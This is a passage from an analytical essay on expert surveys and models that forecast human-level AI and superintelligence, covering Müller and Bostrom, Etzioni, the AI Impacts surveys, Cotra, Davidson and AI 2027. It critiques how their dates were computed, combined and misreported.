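The trouble with 2050 + 30 = 2080 is that the thirty years come with a probability of 75 percent, which the sum ignores. Suppose a forecaster gives HLMI an even chance by 2050 and thinks that, whenever it arrives, there is a 75 percent chance of superintelligence within the next thirty years. Then:

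chance of superintelligence by 2080 ≥ 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5%

This is a lower bound because it counts only the futures in which HLMI arrives by 2050 and superintelligence follows within thirty years. It leaves out, for example, futures in which HLMI arrives in 2060 and superintelligence by 2075, or HLMI arrives in 2030 and superintelligence in 2070.

Getting from the lower bound to an estimate takes some guesswork about the years in between. Suppose the forecaster's chance of HLMI rises evenly from 50 percent in 2050 to 90 percent in 2075. Suppose also that the chance of superintelligence rises evenly from 10 percent two years after HLMI to 75 percent after thirty. If HLMI arrives between 2050 and 2075, superintelligence then has a 46 percent chance, on average, of following by 2080:

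| When HLMI arrives | Chance | Chance that superintelligence follows by 2080 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |
| 2050 to 2075 | 40% | about 46% | about 18% |
| After 2075 or never | 10% | counted as zero | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | about 56% |

The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the table still leaves out cases where superintelligence takes more than thirty years. Even so, on these assumptions, superintelligence is only a little more likely than not to have arrived by 2080. But someone who reads that experts expect it "between 2040 and 2080" will probably take 2080 as the outer limit.

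The most cited researchers also had a median 50 percent year of 2050 for HLMI, but they gave only a 50 percent chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI, so the lower bound on the chance of superintelligence by 2080 falls to 25 percent. The method in the table gives about 39 percent with their figures. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* found that AI researchers gave a median 60 percent chance of machines vastly better than humans within thirty years of HLMI, which would put the lower bound at 30 percent.

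Adding the medians for two steps doesn't necessarily give the median for the total, even when both are known exactly. Suppose AI development requires two steps, one after the other, and each is equally likely to take 10, 20 or 90 years regardless of how long the other takes. The median for each step is 20 years, and adding them gives 40. But in five of the nine equally likely combinations, at least one step takes 90 years, so the median total is 100 years. Forecasts of AI are often skewed towards late dates in the same way, because something that hasn't happened yet can be delayed by centuries but can't arrive before today.

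The median answers to the two questions may also come from different people, so there may be no "median expert" who holds both opinions. The AGI group gave the earliest 50 percent year for HLMI and the highest chance that superintelligence would soon follow, whereas the most cited researchers gave a later year and the lowest chance. A better estimate would combine each person's own answers before summarizing the group, which is possible in principle because Müller and Bostrom published their raw data.

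### How the figures spread

Müller and Bostrom wrote in their conclusion that they had wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions. There they gave the probability of superintelligence following high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as 10 percent within two years and 75 percent within thirty. They were less careful in their abstract, where they wrote that experts expected superintelligence "in less than 30 years" after HLMI, without giving a probability.

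Later writers tended to repeat the shorter version. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, reported that experts expect systems to move toward superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, again without the 75 percent. Other details also changed in copying. AIMultiple writes that 550 participants answered, but that is roughly the number Müller and Bostrom invited. The table in AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists the TOP100 group's 50 percent year as 2040 instead of 2050. Someone probably copied the wrong row, because all three dates listed for that group are the dates for all groups combined. This error makes the most cited researchers look as optimistic as the people at the AGI conferences.

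The survey reached general readers partly through *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), a book about the risks of advanced AI. Bostrom printed the median years for all four groups and warned that the samples were small and might not represent experts in general. For the step to superintelligence, he gave only the combined figures and those of the TOP100 group. Readers could therefore see that the most cited researchers were more doubtful than the respondents as a whole, but not that the AGI group had raised the combined figure.

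Bostrom's own views differed from the respondents'. He thought their 10 percent chance that HLMI would not exist by 2075, or even by 2100, was too low, but he considered a quick step from HLMI to superintelligence more likely than they did. He drew from the surveys only the "weak conclusion" that HLMI has a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, could come much sooner or much later, and might lead to superintelligence fairly soon afterwards. This was far more guarded than his 1998 argument for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the century.

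The NZ Herald left out most of this caution and introduced the numbers as the AI research community's "best predictions". It also described them as the results of four surveys of AI researchers, but they came from one questionnaire, and one of the groups that received it was mostly theorists who did no technical work on AI.

In a 2015 essay on Wait But Why, the blogger Tim Urban turned the survey into a single date for superintelligence. He started with the combined 50 percent year of 2040. For the next step, the survey gave only a 10 percent chance within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty, so he guessed that the median respondent would have put the 50 percent mark at about 20 years. Adding the two gave 2060, which he called the median opinion, "the one right in the center of the world of AI experts".

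Urban showed his working and admitted that the statistics were speculative. His guess of 20 years is reasonable, since a straight line between the two survey figures reaches 50 percent after about 19 years. But no respondent had given a date for superintelligence, and the survey figures imply a later date than 2060. With the combined medians, the method in the table above gives about a 41 percent chance of superintelligence by 2060 and an even chance by the late 2060s.

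Urban's sum also depends heavily on which group is used. The TOP100 group's median chance of superintelligence within thirty years was exactly 50 percent, so the sum is 2050 + 30 = 2080. For the AGI group, linear interpolation gives 50 percent after about 15 years, and the sum is 2055. Urban's 2060 is much closer to the AGI group's date, and it is an estimate for a mixed group in which one camp was heavily represented.

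Urban also replaced the survey's HLMI with "AGI", which he defined as AI at least as capable as a human "across the board". That is a stricter standard than HLMI, which means doing most jobs as well as a typical person. For support, he also cited a poll by the writer James Barrat, in which 42 percent of respondents expected AGI by 2030 and another 25 percent by 2050. Barrat had polled people at the annual AGI conference, the same series that supplied most of Müller and Bostrom's AGI group, so his similar result shows little about what other experts thought.

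### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom's book had given the public a false picture of expert opinion, and ran his own poll. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a single question to 193 of its fellows, people it had honored for major contributions to the field over many years. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when the fellows thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty of them (41 percent) replied.

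| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline denying that experts see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. The subtitle called his respondents "the people who should really know", implying that Bostrom had asked the wrong people. The complaint is partly fair, because the AGI conferences had a large influence on the combined figures. But Bostrom had also asked the hundred most cited authors in the field, and their answers are the natural comparison for those of the AAAI fellows.

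The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which argued that the two sets of results are entirely consistent. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for HLMI to become even 50 percent likely, so most experts could be expected to choose "more than 25 years" for superintelligence. Russell had given that answer himself in Etzioni's poll, and he was still worried about the risks.

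Dafoe and Russell also objected to how Etzioni interpreted the answers. His poll had not asked about danger, but he treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the people who gave that answer saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that, by the same reasoning, climate change would not be a threat either. Müller and Bostrom had asked about harm directly, and more than half of the TOP100 respondents gave at least a 15 percent chance that the effect of HLMI on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That would have exaggerated in the other direction, because people who expect superintelligence don't necessarily think it is inevitable.

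In a response dated November 2, 2016, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He welcomed the agreement that people should judge claims about AI risk by data, but said he and his critics still disagreed on many details.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the dates. "More than 25 years" from March 2016 meant any time after March 2041, so a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 would have ticked the same answer as one who expected it in 2500. So would anyone who believed Urban's date of 2060 or whose opinions matched Müller and Bostrom's medians. Etzioni's poll is good evidence that few leading researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence before the 2040s. It cannot show whether they expected it by 2080, because it had no later cut-off and did not collect probabilities.

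The 25 percent who answered "never" may reflect a real difference, since only 4 percent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said the chance of HLMI would never reach 50 percent. But HLMI is an easier milestone than superintelligence, and some researchers may expect only the first. Doubt was also common at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, where 41 percent of 123 voters thought machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, according to figures that Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organizers.

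Müller and Bostrom disagreed with Etzioni mostly about how to describe the same years. Müller and Bostrom concluded that superintelligence was likely to come "in a few decades" and that research into its effects should begin before it was too late. Etzioni concluded from answers consistent with those dates that superintelligence was too remote to worry about.

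## Surveys of machine-learning researchers from 2016 to 2024

Müller and Bostrom had 170 replies and Etzioni had 80. AI Impacts has since run four larger surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost unchanged questions, so we can track how opinion moved. Respondents gave dates for HLMI and for full automation of labor, when machines could do every job. AI Impacts also asked how likely superintelligence was to follow HLMI within a certain time, but did not ask for a date.

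### Who gets the questionnaire

AI Impacts selects people to survey based on their publications. In 2016 and 2022 it wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to every author whose address it could find, around 20,000 people. Because AI Impacts does not select people for their interest in AGI, these surveys avoid the main weakness of Müller and Bostrom's sample, which included a large share of people from AGI conferences.

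Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, describes her other precautions in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, because mentioning it might have made people worried about AI more likely to take part. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 for about 15 minutes' work and sent several reminders. Before the survey, the team had test respondents talk through the questions aloud to learn how people understood them.

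The surveys' response rate fell from 21 percent in 2016 to about 17 percent in 2022, 15 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. Low response rates bias the forecast dates only if researchers who reply have different expectations from those who don't, and critics suspect they do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

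Grace's first answer is that the response rates are normal, though a normal rate can still produce biased results. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26 percent, but an expected rate of only about 10 percent for questionnaires sent to more than 20,000 people. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4 percent.

Grace's better evidence comes from 2023, when AI Impacts looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate, but made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84 percent of the average rate and, as Grace and colleagues report, expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. A more even response would therefore probably have made the date slightly earlier. These checks can't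 detect whether people who replied held different views from people with the same background who didn't. Grace also shows that people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of human extinction as the whole sample. That is a good reply to critics of the survey's risk figures, but it doesn't test the dates.

When Grace posted *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results, one commenter estimated that AI Impacts had paid respondents about $138,000, and suggested inviting a random 4,000 people instead and offering each perhaps $100. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied by asking how large the non-response bias was supposed to be. The suggestion seems sensible however large the bias is, because thousands of replies already make the random error small, and extra money would be better spent persuading reluctant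 people to respond than adding willing ones. Grace accepts part of this in the FAQ, where she writes that AI Impacts could pay some people much more than $50 and measure what difference it makes.

### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent a set of questions and one of two ways of giving dates, which the respondent uses throughout. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents give the number of years until they think the chance of HLMI having arrived will reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. In the fixed-years framing, they give the chance that HLMI will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both framings produce three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent.

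Both ways of asking should yield the same opinion, but they don't. These were the median answers about HLMI in 2023:

| Way of asking | Median answers |
|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 years, 90% within 50 years |
| Fixed years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |

The fixed-probabilities answers alone put an even chance of HLMI at 2043, while the fixed-years answers put it at 2063. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by wording a question differently, and it also appeared in 2016 and 2022. After AI Impacts has fitted and averaged the curves, the two framings give 17 years and 34 years, or 2040 and 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which framing is more accurate, so the published date of 2047 is a compromise that gives both equal weight.

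To combine the answers, AI Impacts first fits a curve to each person's three points. It uses gamma curves, a family of curves that start at zero and climb towards 100 percent, with two adjustable numbers for shape and scale. If someone gave the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the years t₁, t₂ and t₃, the fitted curve F is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

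AI Impacts then averages the curves of all n respondents, year by year:

average chance by year *t* = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) ÷ n

The survey's 50 percent year is the year in which this average reaches 50 percent.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass exactly through all three points in a respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and judged more than 15 percent of the fits to be extremely poor. For one respondent who gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Replacing the gamma curves with flexible ones that go through all three points hardly changed the average. Using other families of curves or another way of scoring the misses also made little difference.

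The method of averaging matters much more. Averaging the years doesn't work because a few people enter enormous numbers. In 2023 the mean answer for an even chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, and for full automation of labor it was about 784,000 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because no answer can exceed 100 percent, but a confident minority still shifts the result a lot. The mean estimate for the chance of full automation within fifty years was 25 percent, while the median was 10 percent.

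Adamczewski prefers to use the median of respondents' probabilities for each year. The resulting curve starts lower than the averaged one and later overtakes it, which makes the date of the event look more certain. He has "very low" confidence that using the median is an improvement. The average is the forecast of someone who trusts every respondent equally, while the median is the middle respondent's probability, however extreme the others are.

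Neither curve shows how much the respondents differ. The shaded band around the average in the published charts shows how precisely AI Impacts has measured the average opinion, and it gets narrower as more people reply. Adamczewski notes that a band wide enough to hold 95 percent of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. The respondents seem not to have realized how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10 percent said "a lot".

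### How the dates have moved

| When asked | Answers analysed | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts first published the HLMI date from the 2022 survey as 2059, and it became 2060 after small changes to the code and the data cleaning. Both dates are still cited. AIMultiple gives a range of 2040 to 2061 for AGI, and the 2061 probably comes from the 2016 survey. If so, the range starts at the combined median from Müller and Bostrom's survey and ends at a date for a much harder milestone.

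The HLMI date barely moved for six years, then came forward by 13 years in little more than a year. The obvious explanation is the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts also added the new conferences and the journal to its sample, but researchers from those venues held much the same opinions as researchers from the original two. The change in framing can't explain the shift either, because even the more cautious fixed-years answers of 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 in the combined figure for 2022.

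Expectations for narrower tasks changed far less. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the same tasks in 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry or writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, and the dates moved earlier by one year on average. Of the 18 tasks that it could compare with 2016, 15 had moved later. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because a task that people expect within ten years can't move 13 years earlier. Still, it is odd that the date for AI that can do every task moved so much closer when the dates for most individual tasks did not.

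The answers are inconsistent in other ways too. In 2023 the respondents as a group expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. They expected HLMI, which should be better than mathematicians at every task, within 24 years. A different group of about 250 people answered each task question, so perhaps no individual held both opinions. Still, the HLMI date seems to depend more on a general impression of AI progress than on a count of what remains to be done.

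In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The survey asked about machines able to do every or almost every task that people can do, a slightly lower bar than HLMI, and got a 50 percent year of 2060. It also included some of the people who had answered AI Impacts in 2016. As a group, they had given 2062 in 2016 and gave 2076 in 2019. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, but this is a rare case of the same researchers answering twice.

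In most surveys of researchers since 2016, the year by which human-level AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving falls between 2040 and 2070. The popular range of 2040 to 2080 would fairly summarize these surveys if it referred to human-level AI rather than superintelligence.

AI Impacts collected answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. These respondents put HLMI 18 years away, compared with 45 years in the 2016 survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 survey was considerably larger.

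Portfolio also reports AI Impacts' warning that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues used to build the sample. Researchers there might well expect earlier dates. The article notes that the leaders of those companies predict much faster progress than the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

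Adding the missing people would not change the average much, however. If they should make up a tenth of the sample and were all certain that HLMI would come by 2042, the average chance for that date would rise from 50 percent to 55 percent. The more serious complaint is that an average gives people who work with unreleased systems no more weight than people who have only read about them. It is hard to say whether they deserve more, since they may know more but also have a financial stake in the answer.

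The delay is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what researchers think now. The answers were 21 months old when they came out, and forecasts had shifted by 13 years in less time than that between 2022 and 2023. In October 2025 Grace wrote in the FAQ that the results were "coming soon". On the same page she defended publishing outside academic journals because journals are slow and AI survey results are "much more interesting sooner than later". She was right, and the 2024 survey is less useful because it came out late. The date of 2042 is good evidence of what published researchers thought at the end of 2024, but it may have been out of date before anyone outside AI Impacts saw it.

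### Every task and every occupation

In all four surveys, the 50 percent year for full automation of labor is later than the one for HLMI, by 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

Taken literally, the definitions are inconsistent with such a gap. Both set the same standard, HLMI for every task and full automation of labor for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, or is itself one complicated task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The chance of full automation by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of HLMI. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should have had much the same opinions on average, and something about the questions must have caused the gap.

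Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they don't know the cause, but they list several possibilities:

- **The assumption about disruption.** Only the people who answered about HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The others could allow for wars, bans and economic collapse.
- **The warm-up questions.** Before the question about full automation, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking of difficult cases may have made them more cautious.
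- **Physical work.** "Occupations" may bring to mind jobs done with the hands, and "tasks" may not.
- **Use instead of feasibility.** Respondents may have dated the point at which employers replace everyone, although the question told them to think about feasibility.

Disruption can't be the whole explanation, and Adamczewski's figures for 2023 show why. The average curve for full automation reaches 20 percent in 2051. By then the curve for HLMI, which assumes no disruption, is above 50 percent. If both questions are about the same event and disruption accounts for the entire gap, then:

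chance of no disruption by 2051 ≤ 20% ÷ 50% = 40%

Respondents would have to think there was at least a 60 percent chance that a disaster or a ban would stop AI research by the middle of the century. Few people believe that, and anyone who did would be unlikely to give full automation a 50 percent chance later on.

The warm-up questions are a more promising explanation. Full automation requires automating even the hardest occupation, and AI Impacts had just prompted respondents to think of which one that might be. They most often named "computer and mathematical" work, which includes their own. HLMI also requires machines to do every task, but the HLMI question doesn't prompt respondents to think of the hardest one, so many may have pictured a typical task instead. AI Impacts could test this by giving some respondents the list of occupations before the HLMI question.

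Answers to another question give some support to the earlier date. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. At a constant pace, the median area would reach that level 19 years after 2023, much closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. But the 19 years applies to the median area, and full automation depends on the slowest one. The median respondent had also worked in their area for only five years, a short period from which to project a trend.

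Adamczewski argues that both questions are about the same event and that their answers should be combined into a single result. He pooled the 2023 answers, gave the two questions equal weight and used the median curve. The table's rows for the original method are his own recalculation, which gives 2110 for full automation, whereas Grace and colleagues published 2116.

| Question and method | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
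|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labor, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median curve | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled 50 percent year, 2073, is 26 years later than the date most people quote from this survey. The 80 percent year is earlier than the original method gives for either question, because the median curve is unaffected by how late the most doubtful respondents put the event. Adamczewski would rather not quote a 50 percent year at all. He suggests saying that the median expert thinks automation of all tasks or occupations is 20 percent likely by 2048 and 80 percent likely by 2103, and adding that the middle half of the experts gave it between a 1 percent and a 60 percent chance by 2048.

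Pooling is reasonable if the two questions mean the same thing. If respondents understood them differently, as the explanations about physical work and use imply, then 2073 mixes dates for two events and doesn't describe either. But reporting only the HLMI date is worse, and it is what usually happens. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that give at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. A reader who relies on such articles will think that AI researchers expect machines to outdo people at everything by the 2040s. They won't learn that researchers from the same sample, when asked about occupations, put it in the next century.

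In the FAQ, Grace recommends treating the results as rough estimates. She writes that the predictions vary with the wording of the question, and that experts disagree so widely that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average, though the group as a whole might still do well. She argues that the predictions are still worth collecting because governments and companies act on guesses about AI anyway, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

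### What researchers expect after HLMI

AI Impacts also asked what would happen once HLMI existed. In one question, respondents estimated how likely a version of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. In this version, AI systems that do nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29 percent of respondents to the first survey, in 2016, thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21 percent gave it about an even chance, and 50 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median answer was "even chance".

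Two other questions asked about particular consequences, two years and thirty years after HLMI. The table gives the median answers.

| Consequence | Time after HLMI | 2016 | 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress is dramatically faster | 2 years | 20% | 20% |
| | 30 years | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions | 2 years | 10% | 10% |
| | 30 years | 50% | 60% |

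Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, but the median answers about an intelligence explosion did not change. ChatGPT's release seems to have led researchers to expect human-level AI sooner without changing their views on what would follow it.

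AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions is close to superintelligence, so these answers are the closest AI Impacts has to a survey result on superintelligence itself. They give a lower bound on its probability by a given year, like the one for Müller and Bostrom's figures, but not a date. Multiplying a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2042 by the table's 60 percent chance of such AI within the following 30 years gives at least a 30 percent chance of superintelligence by 2072, though this combines a date from 2024 with an answer from 2023.

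Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, objected that respondents' answers about the period after HLMI contradict the definition of HLMI. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, that includes AI research, so he found it strange that respondents gave only a one-in-five chance of dramatically faster progress two years later. His objection is reasonable, and it fits the suspicion that many respondents did not take "every task" literally.

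But the answers can also make sense as they stand. AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility, so HLMI could count as having arrived before many such machines were in use. Two years might not be enough to build them in large numbers, reorganize research around them and run experiments that take time however clever the experimenter is. Researchers who think this way should also expect superintelligence to arrive well after HLMI, as the median answers suggest.

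*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports more recent interviews, in which nearly all participants were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion, or at least to speculate about one, as if it were the natural consequence of automating AI research. Most described AI first speeding up programming, then handling parts of a research project under human direction, and finally running whole research cycles alone. They differed widely on when an explosion would happen and how fast it would be. Interviews with a small group can't show how common an opinion is, and being willing to discuss an explosion isn't the same as expecting one. But if AI researchers in general have become more inclined to expect one, the gap they see between HLMI and superintelligence will have shrunk since 2023, and the 60 percent figure will be too low.

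## Dates from models of computing power and AI research

Surveys rarely record why a respondent picked a particular year. People who build forecasting models have to express their reasons as numbers, from which they calculate a date. These models developed from the crossover formula in futurist books, but they start from the computation needed to train an AI system rather than to run one. Later models also include the feedback loop that Good described.

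### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft that became known as the biological anchors report. She forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. People often quote her dates as dates for AGI, although she defined transformative AI by its effects on the world rather than by comparison with human ability.

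Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system. Nobody knew, so she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The lowest is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 30 years, or a billion seconds, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. The highest, about 10⁴¹ operations, is the computation all nervous systems did during evolution. For most of the anchors in between, she started from an artificial neural network roughly comparable to the brain and estimated how much training it would need. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and combined them into one probability distribution.

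Next she projected what a developer could afford:

effective compute = money spent on training × operations per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

Effective compute combines the gains from bigger training runs and better algorithms in one measure. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the evaluation nonprofit METR defines the progress between two models as how many times more computation the older model's developers would have needed to match the newer model without new algorithms. If a developer doubles its computation and its new algorithms need half as much computation for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold.

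The chance of transformative AI by a given year is then the share of Cotra's distribution that lies below the largest training run anyone could afford by that year. Her median was 2050, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about transformative AI.

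The weights on the anchors are guesses, and they strongly affect the forecast. The lowest and highest anchors differ by 17 powers of ten. If affordable effective compute grew tenfold every three years, for example, developers would reach the highest anchor 51 years after the lowest. Cotra was open about this spread, but few people who quoted 2050 mentioned it. Both of her medians fall within the popular range of 2040 to 2080, but neither is a date for superintelligence.

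### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2023 that kept Cotra's method of estimating the training requirement and added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. He split AI research, on software and hardware, into many tasks. In the model, as effective compute grows, AI can do more of these tasks, so more research gets done, algorithms improve faster, and effective compute grows faster.

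Kurzweil's model has the same kind of loop, but in his version new ideas never become harder to find. Davidson borrowed an equation from economics in which they do. In simplified form:

growth rate of S = k × R ÷ S^β

S is the efficiency of AI software, R is the amount of research, k is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so R is proportional to S and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(1 − β). Growth accelerates if β is below 1, causing an intelligence explosion without any extra chips, and slows down if β is above 1 unless someone keeps adding chips. Good implicitly assumed that β is small enough for an explosion.

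With Davidson's own settings, the model gave a date of 2040 for AGI. He thought AI would probably take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, and that superintelligence would probably follow within another year. The median researcher in AI Impacts' surveys expected a much slower transition. The AI Futures Project notes that Davidson never claimed his model was good at describing what happens after AI research is fully automated, and his estimate for superintelligence depends on that period.

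Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed. With newer figures, his model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. This shift of about a decade came from measurable inputs, which are easy to update in a model. GATE, a similar model from the research group Epoch AI, gives 2034.

### The AI 2027 scenario and its curve

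The best known model-based forecast is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo founded. It is a month-by-month scenario with numerical forecasts in its appendices. In the scenario, AI agents become good enough at programming to speed up AI research in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, AI then passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

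Readers of AI 2027 often took 2027 as the date its authors expected. The authors have since explained that the scenario was faster than their median forecasts, though close to the single year most of them considered most likely. The forecaster Eli Lifland's model gave a median of December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI far more productive than a company's best programmers. His own median was 2030, because he expected the model to have unknown faults.

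The main model started from METR's measurements of time horizons. METR gives AI systems software tasks and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Horizons had been doubling fairly steadily, so one could extend the trend to the long projects that programmers do. But the forecast put substantial weight on a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

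In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a physicist, published a critique of this curve. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date, for the same reason that speed does in Chalmers's example of ever shorter design cycles. The table shows the effect if the first doubling takes six months.

| Doublings needed | Time at a constant pace | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
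|---|---|---|
| 10 (about a thousandfold) | 5 years | 3.3 years |
| 20 (about a millionfold) | 10 years | 4.4 years |
| 30 (about a billionfold) | 15 years | 4.8 years |
| Unlimited | never | 5 years |

On the superexponential curve, the forecast date barely depends on how capable AI is today or how long a project it must be able to handle. An error of a factor of a thousand in either would still give a date within the same few years. Titotal argued that there was too little evidence for a curve that determined so much of the result.

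Lifland conceded some errors but defended the shape of the curve. The AI Futures Project argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, at which point its time horizon will be infinite, so the line must bend upwards at some stage. This follows if such AI will exist, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10 percent is the right figure. Kokotajlo later tested the effect of the curve's shape in the successor model. With his other settings unchanged, switching from the superexponential curve to an ordinary exponential one delayed the forecast date for the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034.

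Other critics questioned the measurements. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for judging leading models at the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks that took people one to two hours, but its time horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task that took two to four hours. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that the tasks are unrealistic and that requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent gives far shorter horizons. Kokotajlo calls the trend the best single source of evidence available, but he agrees with part of the criticism and notes that the people METR timed on long tasks seem to have been more skilled than those it timed on short ones.

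### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* model with the AI Futures Model, which calculates three stages in turn.

The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace the entire programming staff of a leading AI project. The model extends METR's trend to whatever time horizon the user thinks such an AI would need. It adjusts the trend for expected slowdowns in the growth of computing power and staff, and for the help that AI already gives researchers.

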